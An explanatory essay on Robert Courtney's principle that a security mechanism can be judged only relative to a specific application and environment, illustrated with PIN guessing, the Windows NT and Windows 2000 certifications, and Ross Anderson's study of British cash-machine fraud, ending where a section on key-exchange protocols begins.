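# Why security is meaningful only relative to a specific application and environment

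## What the principle says and the terms it needs

Computer security is the work of protecting computers, and the information and services that depend on them, against misuse. Much of that work is choosing mechanisms, such as a cipher to scramble messages, a password check at login, or a lock on the server-room door. Robert H. Courtney, who directed data security at IBM, said in his best-known sentence that nobody can usefully judge how secure a mechanism is "except in the context of a specific application and environment". He therefore held that when buyers and managers ask only whether a mechanism is secure, the question has no useful answer. For example, a cipher that keeps a diary private from a housemate may be worthless for an army's orders, and a password check that works well inside a locked office may fail within hours on the open internet.

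Courtney was IBM's first Director of Data Security, Privacy, and Integrity. From 1981 he worked as an independent consultant and often testified before Congress. Gilbert's *Conference Report* (1994) recorded this career after the 1993 US National Computer Security Conference honoured him with the National Computer Systems Security Award for his contributions to the field. According to CERIAS's *The NCSS Award*, the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency gave the award each year.

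The famous wording reaches us through one man, William Hugh Murray. He also spent more than 25 years at IBM, where, according to Communications of the ACM, he managed the development of access controls and advised customers on security. The earliest dated version found is a slide, USENIX's *Courtney’s Laws*, from a talk Murray gave in 2000. It uses "security" in general, without the word "mechanism". The fuller sentence appears in a post on his blog, *What does it Mean to Say a System is Trusted?* (Murray, 2010). Another post from that year has "the effectiveness of a security mechanism" instead (Murray, 2010).

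The sentence has not turned up in anything Courtney published. His 1988 article on who in a company should answer for data security, which Swanson and Lennon (1991) reprinted for NIST in *Computer Security*, doesn't contain it but makes a similar point. He warned that what has worked well for others may not work in the reader's own situation. Courtney (1981) had already argued in *Democratization of White-Collar Crime* that nobody can choose sensible controls without a reasonably accurate definition of the problem, and that companies that prepare mainly for brilliant intruders usually fail because honest people's mistakes cost them more. The idea is clearly his, though the exact wording may come partly from Murray's memory.

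### The terms

A mechanism is any part whose job is to protect something, such as a cipher, a PIN check, or an AI model's trained refusals to help with a crime. The application is what someone uses the mechanism for, including what is at stake if it fails. The same PIN check could guard a gym locker or a bank account. The environment is everything around the mechanism that affects whether it works, such as attackers, careless users, other software, the network and the people who can physically reach the machine. Murray at one point equates the environment with threats, including natural ones, and recalls that for the first three decades of computing fire and water mattered more than people did. The broader definition is safer because it also covers things that are not threats, such as a badly written program on the same machine that can defeat a password check.

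A security policy states what must not happen, for instance "no customer's PIN becomes known to staff". Ross Anderson (2008), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of a standard textbook, uses the hijackings of September 11, 2001 to distinguish policy from the mechanism that enforces it. The hijackers carried knives through airport screening, but the rules then allowed blades of up to three inches, and as far as Anderson knows the screeners followed the rules. The mechanism worked, but the policy was wrong. A policy also needs a scope. *Computers at Risk*, a 1991 report from the National Academies Press, says a policy should state both the organisation's security need and the range of circumstances in which the organisation must meet it.

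An attacker is anyone who tries to make the policy fail, whether an outsider or an employee. A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about what attackers want, know, can do and can reach. Fred Schneider (2007), in *Schneider on Security*, warns against designing the defences before describing the attacker, since a designer who does so may well defend against the wrong one.

"Vulnerability", "threat" and "risk" are often mistaken for synonyms. A vulnerability is a weakness that some attacker could use, whether or not any attacker would. Schneider uses "threat" for the attackers themselves, whereas Murray calls a hostile state a "threat source" and keeps "threat" for something that has both a source and a rate. Murray's usage is more useful because it includes a rate, which a vulnerability alone lacks.

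In the 1980s Wim van Eck showed that computer screens gave off radio signals that someone outside the building could pick up and display with adapted television equipment. Murray bought a replica of van Eck's equipment and gave it to two IBM engineers, who assured him that repeating the experiment would be easy. The best they showed him was a screen, two metres from the original, that lit up in a recognisably related pattern but was hardly readable. Murray concluded that the leak was "a vulnerability without a threat". An attacker uses a method only if it is cheaper than the alternatives, and this one almost never was. He allowed that the same leak could be a threat to an organisation with very sensitive applications, a nation state for an adversary, and security otherwise so good that the screens were its weak link.

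Risk combines how often a threat is likely to succeed with how much each success would cost. In another of the laws on Murray's slide, Courtney advised never spending more to remove a vulnerability than it would cost to tolerate it. Nobody can follow that advice from a description of the mechanism alone, because the cost of tolerating a vulnerability depends on what the mechanism protects.

### Security as a relation

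With these terms the principle can take an exact form. A complete security claim looks like this: mechanism M upholds policy P against every attacker in class A, in every setting in class E, except with probability at most e. In symbols, for every attacker *a* in A and every setting *s* in E,

$$\Pr[\,a \text{ makes } P \text{ fail when } M \text{ operates in } s\,] \le e$$

where Pr stands for "the probability that". Courtney's "application" largely fixes P and, through the stakes, how large an e anyone can live with. His "environment" supplies both A and E. The formula lists attackers apart from the rest of the surroundings because either can change while the other stays put.

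"M is secure" specifies only M and leaves P, A, E and e blank. It is as unfinished as "Leeds is north of", even though it sounds complete. A speaker can fill the blanks to get almost any verdict. For example, if A contains nobody, every mechanism passes. If A includes an attacker who already holds the key, and e is zero, nearly every mechanism fails. Murray (2010), in *The Principle is*, admits that when people ask him whether some mechanism is secure, the temptation to say yes or no is almost irresistible. He made a habit of reciting the principle first, to keep himself from saying something foolish.

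Widening A or E makes the claim stronger, since the policy must hold against more attackers or in more environments. A claim that is true of a wide class is true of every narrower class inside it, but the reverse does not follow. Tests take place in narrow conditions, yet people often quote the results as if they applied to wide ones.

An encounter Murray had in the late 1960s shows how far the widening can go. He had built the access controls for IBM's Advanced Administrative System, a shared computer meant for 5,000 users. Its users could not write programs, its programmers could not use it, and nobody could change a program while the system was running. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, an early authority on the subject, dismissed the work as trivial because it did not cover "the general case", in which any user may write and run any program. Murray remarks that one might think such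 a question excludes any useful answer. Ware's question was a fair one for a research programme, since some computers would have to serve users who program, but it did not apply to IBM's system because it put into A a kind of user whom that system did not admit.

The relation also clears up an old quarrel about whether security comes in degrees. On a cryptography mailing list in 2016, Peter Fairbrother proposed as a law that security is a Boolean, either yes or no. In an exchange preserved by Mitchell (2016) in *The Laws (was the principles) of secure information systems design*, Ron Garret disagreed vehemently, writing that security is "only meaningful with respect to a threat model". Their positions were closer than they sounded, because once somebody has filled every blank, the claim is either true or false. Smith (2016), who had worked with formal proofs of security, explained in *Binary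 security (was The Laws of secure information systems design)* that such proofs define security narrowly enough to make it a provable yes-or-no matter. That definition excludes many threats, so the honest answer is "Yes, but.." followed by all the conditions.

### One PIN, several verdicts

A bank issues a cash card with a random four-digit PIN. The policy is that only the customer can get the PIN accepted. The attacker is a thief who has the card but knows nothing about the PIN, and the setting is a cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong tries. The thief can try three of the 10,000 equally likely PINs, so the chance of success is 3 in 10,000. The claim "this PIN is secure" is therefore true for any e of 0.0003 or more.

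Now suppose that a thief steals a file in which the bank keeps the PINs in scrambled form. He can run guesses through the same scrambling on his own computer until one matches, and no machine counts his tries. He always succeeds within 10,000 guesses, and after about 5,000 on average, so even at one guess a second he needs less than three hours. The PIN still has four digits, but most of its protection came from the limit on guessing, which is now gone. The result is the same even if the limit is considered part of the mechanism rather than its surroundings, because a thief with the file can bypass the mechanism.

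The claim also fails if the attacker is different. Someone who watched the customer type needs only one try, even though the machine and its limit on tries are the same.

The verdict can also depend on the policy. A customer cares about one card, and a 0.03% chance that a thief guesses its PIN may well satisfy her. Her bank may care that no thief gets into any account at all. If a gang has 1,000 stolen cards and three tries on each, the chance that it guesses at least one PIN is 1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. The customer and the bank can therefore both calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same cash machine and PINs.

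Murray points out that we often know the most effort an attack could require, because trying every possibility always works eventually, but we never know the least, because nobody can list all the ways a mechanism might fail. For the stolen file, the maximum is 10,000 guesses, but the man looking over a shoulder needs far less effort.

### Neither "nothing is secure" nor a matter of opinion

The principle does not imply that nothing is secure, which is one of two mistaken conclusions that people new to it tend to draw. The usual argument for this conclusion is that a single vulnerability makes a system insecure and every system of any size has one. Gaynor replies in *The worst truism in information security* that skilled practitioners reason more like economists. Murray observes that declaring everything insecure is a good way to get one's name in the paper but not particularly helpful. Calling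 everything insecure also gives a bank no reason to prefer three tries to unlimited ones, and it judges security without a context, which Courtney's sentence rules out.

Murray tests a mechanism by asking whether an attack costs more than success is worth or, in a second version, whether the mechanism behaves as expected in its intended application and environment. The expectation can be modest, such as resisting 80% of attacks, so a mechanism can pass even if a clever person could break it. Murray notes that security people often reject new mechanisms because they know how to break them, yet rely on passwords, which they also know how to break. The cost test also requires specifying the attacker, because attackers treat knowledge they already have as cheap, and the cost of an attack therefore depends on who makes it.

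Security can be relative to a context without being a matter of opinion, just as a car's speed is relative to the road but can still be measured. The choice of policy does depend on people's interests. Anderson points out that to a company "security" may mean being able to read all its employees' email, while to the employees it may mean that the company cannot. Analyzing the mail server won't settle whose interests should prevail. But once they have agreed on a policy, whether the server upholds it is a question of fact, even if nobody yet knows the answer.

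### "Our MVS"

Murray describes a client whose reasoning, to his surprise, matched Courtney's. A property and casualty insurer was about to offer new e-commerce services over the public network and hired consultants, including Murray, to help it do so conservatively. They recommended running each connected application on a dedicated machine, where nothing else could interfere with it. The client asked them to write "trusted systems" instead, and they agreed that this described the aim better. Then they learned that the client meant to use its mainframe, which ran IBM's operating system MVS. When asked whether it really trusted MVS, the client said no, "We trust our MVS." The company had run it for twenty years and managed it scrupulously. The auditors nodded, and then the consultants did too.

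The insurer's claim covered one installation of MVS, with its own settings and staff, rather than MVS as IBM shipped it to thousands of customers. That is a much narrower class E, and the insurer had evidence about it. Murray (2017) later made the general point that neither IBM nor Microsoft can build a system that is safe for all applications and environments, just as nobody can design an aeroplane that is never unsafe, only one that a crew can operate safely. Anderson traces a good deal of trouble to the word "system", which may mean a single product or the product together with its software, staff and customers. Vendors and evaluators tend to mean the product, while businesses tend to mean the whole. He reports that many systems were certified as secure because their hardware deserved it, but "broke badly" when someone ran a particular application on them.

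Still, the consultants may have agreed a little too soon. The insurer had earned its confidence over twenty years of existing work. Its scrupulous management would carry over to the new services, but its good record against its own staff would carry over much less well, because those services would expose the mainframe to attack by strangers on a public network.

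## Windows security certificates and the conditions attached to them

The insurer trusted its mainframe because it had run the machine for twenty years. A buyer of new software has no such record and usually cannot inspect the vendor's code, so several governments set up schemes in which independent experts examine a product and publish a rating. The rating applies only to the evaluated configuration, meaning the exact version, settings and surroundings that the evaluation covered. The same limit applies to test results for an AI model. Windows has held such ratings since 1995.

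### The C2 rating of Windows NT 3.5

The American criteria were published in a Defense Department book known as the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. It graded systems from D, the lowest, up to A, and C2 was the higher of the two C grades. In its security guide for Windows NT, an operating system for business, Microsoft lists what C2 required. Each user had to log in under a unique identity. The owner of a file decided who could open it, and the system recorded who did what. No program could read data that another had left in memory or on disk. These features let an organisation enforce a security policy, but Microsoft says the evaluation "does not dictate what that policy should be".

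Microsoft submitted Windows NT for evaluation in 1991, and the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), began evaluating it in early 1992. The evaluation was so large that Microsoft and the center agreed to finish the core of the system first and leave networking for later. On 31 July 1995, the center gave the C2 rating to version 3.5 with Service Pack 3, a bundle of fixes.

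*NT scales C2 security heights* (Webster, 1999) cites a report from The Register that this rating had required administrators to disable both networking and the floppy disk drive. Microsoft's guide confirms the networking condition, since it limits the rating to "stand-alone" machines of three models, two from Compaq and one from Digital. Kenneth Moss, who led Microsoft's C2 team, confirmed to Government Computer News in 1995 that the two Compaq machines had their floppy drives disabled. The article is now online at Route Fifty as *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure*.

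The floppy drive mattered because of a demonstration that spring, a few months before the rating. At a military communications conference in Washington, a security consultant named Robert Wainright started a PC from a floppy disk instead of letting NT load. NT enforces file permissions only while it is running, so Wainright was able to read, copy and delete protected files with commercial utilities. He left no trace because NT wasn't running to record what he did.

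The Defense Information Systems Agency, which ran a large military network, had meanwhile hired the company I-NET to review NT. I-NET concluded on 16 June that the floppy problem made NT "incapable of providing the required C2 security features". Six weeks later NT had its C2 rating. NSA told the newspaper that no operating system could receive one unless the system and its hardware together prevented unauthorised starts from a floppy. Both verdicts could be right, because I-NET was judging NT on a PC with a working floppy drive and NSA was judging it on a PC without one.

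NT's rating covered only computers that were not connected to a network, but the military used NT on networked computers. The Defense Department had bought close to 100,000 copies in three years, and its users included the 1,400 people on a top-secret network that served the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The information agency planned to put NT on every system connected to a network of 6,500 nodes. When the newspaper asked the agency's chief information officer, Sarah Jane League, about the floppy problem, she answered, "We look to NSA for authority on these matters", and added that NSA had just certified NT. She said she did not know of I-NET's conclusions, although her agency had commissioned them.

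Moss argued that administrators had to keep users away from the power switch, the floppy drive and the computer's case. Industry experts replied that people with security clearances who work in restricted buildings rarely take such precautions. Several of these experts worked for firms that sold plug-in cards to lock the floppy drive, but Wainright's demonstration did not depend on their claims.

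One consultant blamed the Orange Book's origins in the mainframe era, when everyone shared one computer behind glass. That seems right. A clerk who wanted to snoop in a colleague's files on a mainframe sat at a terminal in another room, whereas a clerk at a desktop PC can reach the power switch. On mainframes, the assumption that nobody untrusted could touch the machine left out few of the people C2 was supposed to restrain, but on PCs it left out many.

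### Evaluating a product and certifying an installation

On paper, the official scheme addressed this by separating the evaluation of a product from the certification of a particular installation, including its hardware, software and environment. Microsoft told customers in a support article that "no operating system is ever C2 certified". For government work, the responsible authorities then decided whether the planned use was acceptable, a step called accreditation.

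In an example from Microsoft's guide, a university computing lab might only need to stop students from starting machines from a floppy disk. A top-secret military laboratory might also need fibre-optic cable, so that its network gives off no signals that an outsider could pick up. The operating system and its rating are the same in both places, but the certification procedure applies Courtney's principle, so the plans differ according to the data and the dangers.

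Trade writing about NT blurred the distinction between a product and a certified system. Lent (1995), in *C2 Certification*, told readers that NT had won "C2 certification", though she also correctly explained that NT could be one component of a C2-certified system. League used the word the same way. The confusion mattered because someone who believes the product is certified has no reason to certify the installation.

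On 2 December 1999 the US government announced a C2 rating for NT 4.0. According to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999), the evaluation covered servers and workstations in six roles, both networked and stand-alone. This removed the stand-alone condition that had made the earlier rating irrelevant to most offices, but the new rating had other conditions. It applied to NT 4.0 with Service Pack 6a and one further patch, on a handful of Compaq models, and Microsoft warned that customers could not substitute any other model. In a set-up checklist, Microsoft also told administrators to set a power-on password and enable "hardware boot protection" before installing Windows. Both measures defend against the kind of attack Wainright had shown.

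The evaluation also assumed that every machine on the network trusted the same people. Microsoft acknowledged that NT had no mechanism to enforce this and left it to each organisation's procedures. The rating therefore applied only to networks under unified control.

In *Windows NT 4.0 and C2*, a list of questions and answers, Microsoft conceded that not all customers would use the evaluated configuration, but argued that the rating still mattered to them because outside experts had examined NT. This argument has some merit, since evaluators could demand changes at any point, and any mistake Microsoft corrected for them was corrected for every customer. These benefits raise a customer's general confidence in the product, but they do not establish that a particular policy will hold on a different network with other settings and users.

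### Windows 2000 and its well-behaved users

According to Microsoft's *Common Criteria Certification*, an international standard called the Common Criteria then replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart. The new standard divides the old grade into separate parts. A protection profile lists standard requirements for one type of product, such as operating systems, and assumptions about how people will use it. A security target is a document that states, for a single product, the version, the protections claimed and the conditions they depend on. The Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, rates how thoroughly the evaluators checked that the product meets its security target.

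The protection profile and the security target specify the policy, the attackers and the settings that a security claim depends on. The assurance level describes only the strength of the evidence, but people quote it because it is the only one of the three that looks like a grade.

Windows 2000 received its certificate in October 2002, at EAL4 plus an extra requirement about repairing flaws. In its press release, Microsoft (2002) said the certificate covered the broadest set of "real-world scenarios" that any operating system had achieved. The release included the level and a tribute from Richard Clarke, chair of the President's board on protecting critical infrastructure, but did not name the protection profile or mention any of its assumptions.

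That profile was NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which NSA had based on C2 and issued to replace it. NSA intended it for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It added that the profile was not meant for determined attacks by hostile and well-funded opponents. The assumptions behind it were demanding:

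- The computers stand in controlled facilities that keep unauthorised people away from them.
- Administrators are competent, and are neither careless nor hostile.
- Authorised users cooperate, in a benign environment.
- Every other system with which the computer communicates is under the same management and the same security policy.

The last assumption rules out the open internet. NSA also chose to derive the requirements from a general policy rather than list the threats that a conforming product would counter, so a customer has to work out the class of attackers from the assumptions.

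The official US account of the evaluation is *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), published by NIAP, the government partnership that oversaw the testing laboratory. The report describes "a relatively benign environment" in which every user is cleared for information as sensitive as any on the system. In the same paragraph, it states that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to bypass the controls, which is hard to reconcile with NSA's cooperating users. Perhaps NIAP and NSA both had in mind a nosy colleague who tries to open a few restricted files, which would count as a casual attempt. But a company worried about a skilled and resentful employee would find different answers in the two documents.

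### Shapiro's attack and the reply

The best-known criticism came from Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who was building a rival research system called EROS. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro wrote that an EAL4 rating by itself "tells you absolutely nothing useful". If a customer needs a program that paints the screen black, a vendor could write one that very reliably paints it red and get that evaluated at EAL4. The evaluators would be right to have confidence in the program, but the customer would have no use for it.

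Shapiro then explained in plain English that NSA's assumptions meant customers should not connect Windows 2000 to the internet, run email on it, or install software unless they completely trusted its developer. He conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed and that commercial Unix-based systems, including, in his view, Linux, were no better in this respect. He still concluded that a rigorous government certificate now confirmed what experts had long said, that Windows security was hopelessly inadequate. He dismissed EAL4 itself as mostly paperwork, with essentially no inspection of the code.

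Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, agreed that the profile was not enough for a computer on the internet, but asked who had said it was. He argued that anyone who wanted to know what the certificate covered could read the security target, and that it was not the fault of the Common Criteria if people compared products by their assurance levels alone. Correcting Shapiro, he also noted that evaluators at EAL4 must examine a sample of the code and carry out their own vulnerability analysis, although this analysis only has to show resistance to attackers with low "attack potential".

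Jarvis was right about the code, and the jibe about paperwork went too far even by Shapiro's own account. Writing on a cryptography mailing list in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) called the gap between EAL3 and EAL4 "significant and meaningful", because at EAL4 the evaluators examine the design documents. His main conclusion also went too far, since showing that a product meets weak requirements is no evidence that it fails strong ones. Windows 2000 may well have been unfit for the internet, but showing that required other evidence.

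Jarvis was too easy on the people who announced the certificate. The conditions were public, but Microsoft's press release said that Windows 2000 had reached EAL4 in real-world scenarios, without hinting that a profile existed or that it assumed friendly users. It is a little unfair to blame someone who read only that for ignoring the scope. *C2* and *EAL4* were accurate summaries for people who knew the documents behind them. To everyone else, the ratings without their conditions sounded like a judgment of Windows in every setting. *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), an article for Windows professionals, gave a fairer summary when it said the certificate showed that Windows 2000 was "securable", but not that it was secure.

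### Windows 11

Certificates still come with conditions, and the certifiers now state them bluntly. CCN's *Certification Report* (2026), which Spain's national cryptology centre published in January 2026, covers Windows 11, Windows Server 2025 and some related products. It warns that it is not possible to assure secure operation if a customer cannot meet every assumption about the environment. It also says that the results and the certificate "do not guarantee any resistance" to any threat that the security target leaves out.

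In the security target, Microsoft (2025) lists attackers whom NSA's 1999 profile mostly assumed were absent, including someone on the network who reads or alters traffic, an attacker who has taken over an application, and someone who gets hold of the device for a short time. Microsoft still assumes that the underlying hardware is trustworthy, that the administrator is neither careless nor hostile, and that the user is not "willfully negligent or hostile". However, malicious software may act in the user's name, so protections against it remain in scope. For the private-network feature that staff use to reach an office from outside, Microsoft assumes physical security that matches the value of the data, and states that the requirements cannot protect against an insider. The certificate would therefore also not cover the moles in the Defense Department whom the critics of 1995 worried about.

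The Spanish report on Windows 11 gives no EAL number. Its entry for the evaluation level refers to the protection profile, so anyone who quotes the level has to at least name the requirements. A comparison with the 2002 certificate for Windows 2000 shows why this is an improvement. The laboratory tested every security function in the Windows 11 target, but the assurance requirements call for a functional specification and not the design documents and code samples that EAL4 evaluators examine. The Windows 11 certificate therefore makes a broader claim, based on an examination that is shallower in that respect. A buyer who ranked the two certificates by depth of examination alone would prefer the one for Windows 2000, even though it assumed that a computer would never communicate with a stranger's computer.

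The certificate covers named builds of Windows with all critical updates as of 1 July 2025, but the report appeared more than six months later. Under a strict reading, customers could keep running the evaluated configuration only by going without newer security fixes. Microsoft had the same problem with NT, when it found it almost impossible to keep every version evaluated on time. Most customers should install the fixes, even though no evaluator has examined the resulting configuration.

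## Cash machines designed against the wrong attackers

Microsoft and NSA published their assumptions about attackers, even if few customers read them. The engineers who designed cash-machine networks in the 1970s and 1980s also made assumptions about attackers, but banks said little about the frauds they suffered, so outsiders could not check those assumptions against actual crimes. Ross Anderson did so in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). He contrasted banking with aviation, where investigators examine each crash in public and designers learn from it.

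Anderson's evidence came largely from a lawsuit. In 1992 hundreds of customers sued British banks and building societies over "phantom withdrawals", which they said they had not made. The customers' side hired Anderson as an expert. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements, searched the literature, and drew on his own work designing cryptographic equipment for the financial sector. He was working for one side, and for legal reasons he left some banks unnamed, which makes his cases hard to check. Cases gathered from complaints may also understate skilled thefts, whose causes are harder to trace, although such thefts should still have produced complaints because customers would notice the missing money.

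### How a bank protected its PINs

Most cash machines used some variant of an IBM system that calculated each PIN from the customer's account number. The bank encrypted the number with a published cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and a secret number called the PIN key. In Anderson's example, the cipher turns the account number 8807012345691715 into A2CE126C69AEC82D. The bank then replaces the letters with digits (A becomes 0, B becomes 1, and so on) and keeps the first four digits, which gives 0224. If the customer prefers 6789, the bank adds an offset of 6565, one digit at a time.

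Anyone who learned the PIN key could forge a working card for any customer's account, so the designers took elaborate precautions to keep it secret. Two officials each carried half of another key to the branch and typed it into the machine, and the bank's central computer then sent the PIN key encrypted under that second key. Banks could also buy a security module, which Anderson describes as "basically a PC in a safe", so that their own programmers never saw a PIN or a key unencrypted. The designers originally wanted to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two bank employees conspired.

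The industry had imported its cryptographic expertise from government, along with a threat model. According to Anderson, designers wrongly assumed that criminals would have the skills of a government signals agency and would break ciphers or manipulate messages between the machine and the bank. He says they were also wrong to assume that each bank would employ people who could assemble the equipment properly, or would hire competent consultants.

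### The thefts that happened

By the 1994 version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson had hundreds of documented failures of cash-machine security, and only two involved the kind of skilled attack the designers expected. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card data and PINs from a phone line. In the other, technicians programmed a communications processor to approve every withdrawal at a machine where accomplices were waiting. Even in these cases, the thieves were technicians with access to the equipment, and they apparently didn't need to break a cipher.

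The three main causes of phantom withdrawals were program errors, cards stolen in the post, and theft by bank staff. Program errors cost customers money even though no attacker is involved. Before the litigation, the minister responsible for banking put the error rate at about 1 in 1.5 million transactions. After pressure from lawyers, the official figure rose in steps to 1 in 34,000, which would mean about 30,000 phantom withdrawals a year in Britain.

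Thieves who intercepted the post accounted for an estimated 30% of all British payment card losses. In Cambridge about 4,000 people opened bank accounts every October, and their cards and PINs arrived in college pigeonholes that anyone could reach. Anderson's bank could not send a card by recorded delivery, because the designers of its system had not foreseen the need.

Other thieves took advantage of careless design. One make of machine paid out ten banknotes when someone typed a fourteen-digit test sequence. One bank printed the sequence in its branch manual, and three years later losses suddenly began. A large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. Criminals found that they could change the account number on their own card to a victim's and withdraw the victim's money with their own PIN, so they didn't need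 to decrypt the victim's PIN.

Bank staff had even easier methods. A clerk in Hastings issued himself an extra card for a housewife's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank left items off its posted statements if they had already appeared on a statement from a cash machine, and the clerk used this to hide the thefts. When she complained, the bank refused to believe her, and it found the thief only because he confessed. Another bank required two people to handle unissued cards and PINs. A protégé of the deputy managing director abolished this rule to cut costs, and losses rose tenfold.

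Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect about two thefts of them by employees every business day. He based this on the roughly 1% of staff that banks in the English-speaking world dismiss each year for disciplinary reasons, often for petty theft. He does not show the rest of the calculation, but 500 dismissals over about 250 business days make two a day, so he seems to have assumed roughly one such theft per dismissal. The figure is a rough guess, since it would be too high if most of those employees had done something else and too low if most thieves kept their jobs, but even a tenth of it would mean about one theft a week.

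### Courtney's figures on mistakes and theft

Courtney had found a similar pattern in a wider range of organisations. In the 1988 article that Swanson and Lennon reprinted, he attributed 50 to 80% of losses from computer security problems to mistakes. Dishonest employees were the second-largest cause. He was convinced that crooks would never do more damage to data than incompetent people.

The range for mistakes came from a survey of 2,500 organisations. Courtney thought it almost impossible to add up such losses from incident reports, so he asked the organisations to rank the types of loss and estimate their relative sizes. He gave a wide range because their answers were informed guesses.

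Courtney's figures on thieves came from a separate set of 1,474 cases of computer-related theft or malicious damage over three years. Employees in the lowest-paid 40% committed slightly more than 80% of the theft, and most of them were clerks who entered data, maintained files or answered queries. Technically skilled staff committed very little. Courtney admitted that he could not know what fraction of all cases he had, but he believed the sample was statistically significant. Even a sample this large could be biased, because clerks may be easier to catch than programmers.

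He had also once misread his own data. For several years he saw very little theft by the best-paid fifth of employees and attributed this to their greater integrity. He later decided that they had lacked the technical skill to steal. As personal computers spread to senior offices, losses to this group grew by an estimated 18% a year, but he did not expect that pace to last.

### Who pays for a disputed withdrawal

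The environment of a cash machine includes the law on who bears a loss. In 1980 a New York court believed Dorothy Judd, a customer who denied making withdrawals that Citibank said she must have made. The Federal Reserve then required American banks to refund disputed electronic withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks insisted that their systems could not be at fault, and told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. False claims under the American rule cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers predicted a very large number of them.

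*Liability and Computer Security* reports that American banks bought less security equipment than British banks, even though American banks bore the losses. British banks used hardware security modules, while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software, from which their own programmers could extract the key. Anderson concludes that British banks wanted the modules mainly to cite when fighting customers' claims, whereas American banks could gain only the advertised protection and did not think it worth the price. This is plausible, but his 1993 paper also gives more practical reasons why American banks did without the modules, including their cost and the difficulty of installing them.

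The British rule also kept banks from learning about fraud. Without central records of complaints, they could not track patterns in it, and dishonest staff knew nobody was likely to investigate. The banks argued that a computer fault would scatter false withdrawals around the country, so withdrawals near a customer's home must be caused by the customer's negligence. But thefts by local branch staff also tend to happen near the customer's home, so these thefts seemed to confirm the banks' theory.

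John Munden, a police constable, found six withdrawals totalling £460 that he did not recall making. When he complained, his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed that the bank had between 150 and 200 other disputed transactions and had investigated none of them. Munden was convicted in 1994 but later won his appeal. The bank used an access-control product with a C2 rating, the same grade Windows NT received, but it did not know about the rating, which had no bearing on the case. The C2 evaluators had not assessed whether a bank's records were reliable enough to convict a customer.

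Criminals could also exploit the banks' confidence. Conspiring to do something physically impossible is not a crime, so two men accused in Bristol of conspiring to forge cards threatened to call a banking expert to testify that their plan could not have worked. A journalist defeated this defence by altering one of the bank's cards after Anderson explained the principle to her.

### The case for assuming the strongest attacker

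A designer might reply that planning for the strongest attacker is still wise, since a system that could stop a signals agency should easily stop a pickpocket.

This approach does provide a margin of safety against attackers who improve. Anderson cites a Canadian study which found that it would cost about £30,000 in specialist computer time to recover one of the keys that protect PINs between banks by trying every possible DES key. Organised criminals could afford that. He also warns that threats do not change smoothly. In many countries organised crime ignored cash machines for years, and losses rose dramatically once it began to target them. A bank that had prepared only for last year's thieves could therefore be in trouble very quickly, and replacing the cipher in a working network is slow.

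The approach did not stop the Hastings clerk, because the designers had defined "strongest" mainly by technical skill. The clerk had authority to issue cards, which a codebreaker lacks, so a defence that stops every skilled attacker may still not stop him. Courtney wrote that restricting access does little against such employees, because they abuse the access they need for their work. He recommended identifying each user, recording what they do and examining the records intelligently.

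The designers had considered insiders to some extent, since they built the security module to stop programmers and split the keys to stop a lone employee. But splitting a key works only if the two holders keep their halves apart. Many branch managers gave both halves to the maintenance engineer, because they disliked standing around while he worked and some older managers thought typing was beneath them. The designers had assumed that both the attackers and the people running the system would be very capable. Their elaborate defences against such attackers made the system harder to run well, because few bank staff understood the equipment.

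Anderson recommended studying what is likely to go wrong instead of everything that might. That is good advice for a bank with twenty years of losses to examine, but a new system has no such record, and old losses reflect past attackers, who may differ from future ones. It seems better to use a generous security margin where it adds little overhead, as with a longer key, and to list separately everyone whose job already lets them bypass that protection.

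### Card fraud since then

British card fraud is now very different. Criminals took £594.9 million through card fraud in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. Cards stolen in the post accounted for only £2.8 million, less than half of one per cent. Counterfeit cards cost £4.7 million, down from £36.9 million in 2016, and UK Finance credits the long decline to chips, which are much harder to copy than magnetic strips. Fraud at cash machines came to £25.7 million. The report has no separate category for theft by bank staff, so it doesn't show whether that has declined too.

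About £423.5 million, or 71% of the total, came from remote purchases, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by mail order. The criminal doesn't need the card, so the chip doesn't prevent this fraud even if it is impossible to copy. Banks added one-time passcodes for online payments, but criminals now trick customers into revealing them. UK Finance says the codes and related checks have still reduced the average loss per case.

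Customers lost almost as much again, £576.4 million, in scams where they made the payment themselves, for instance into a fake investment. A PIN or passcode cannot prevent this, because the genuine customer is using it.

Technical attacks on the machines have also grown, as Anderson feared. The FBI's *Increase in Malware Enabled ATM Jackpotting Incidents Across United States* (2026) counts 1,900 reported cases since 2020 of "jackpotting", in which criminals make a machine pay out cash without a legitimate transaction. More than 700 of them happened in 2025, with losses above $20 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the US Justice Department's total as about $40.73 million since 2021. These sums are small compared with British remote-purchase fraud alone, but Anderson's count of two skilled attacks is now badly out of date.

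The British rules on liability have moved towards the American ones. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many fraud victims who authorised the payments themselves, and in the first year victims recovered 88% of the losses the rules covered. UK Finance complains that banks alone must pay, although 66% of these scams begin online, and argues that technology and telecoms companies would do more to stop fraud if they shared the cost.

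## Key-exchange protocols that fail when their surroundings change

The engineers who built cash-machine networks planned for highly skilled outsiders, but the thieves were clerks. Researchers designing protocols for computer networks in the same years also expected attacks from outside. But they published their designs in full, so anyone can see exactly which assumption each later attack violated.

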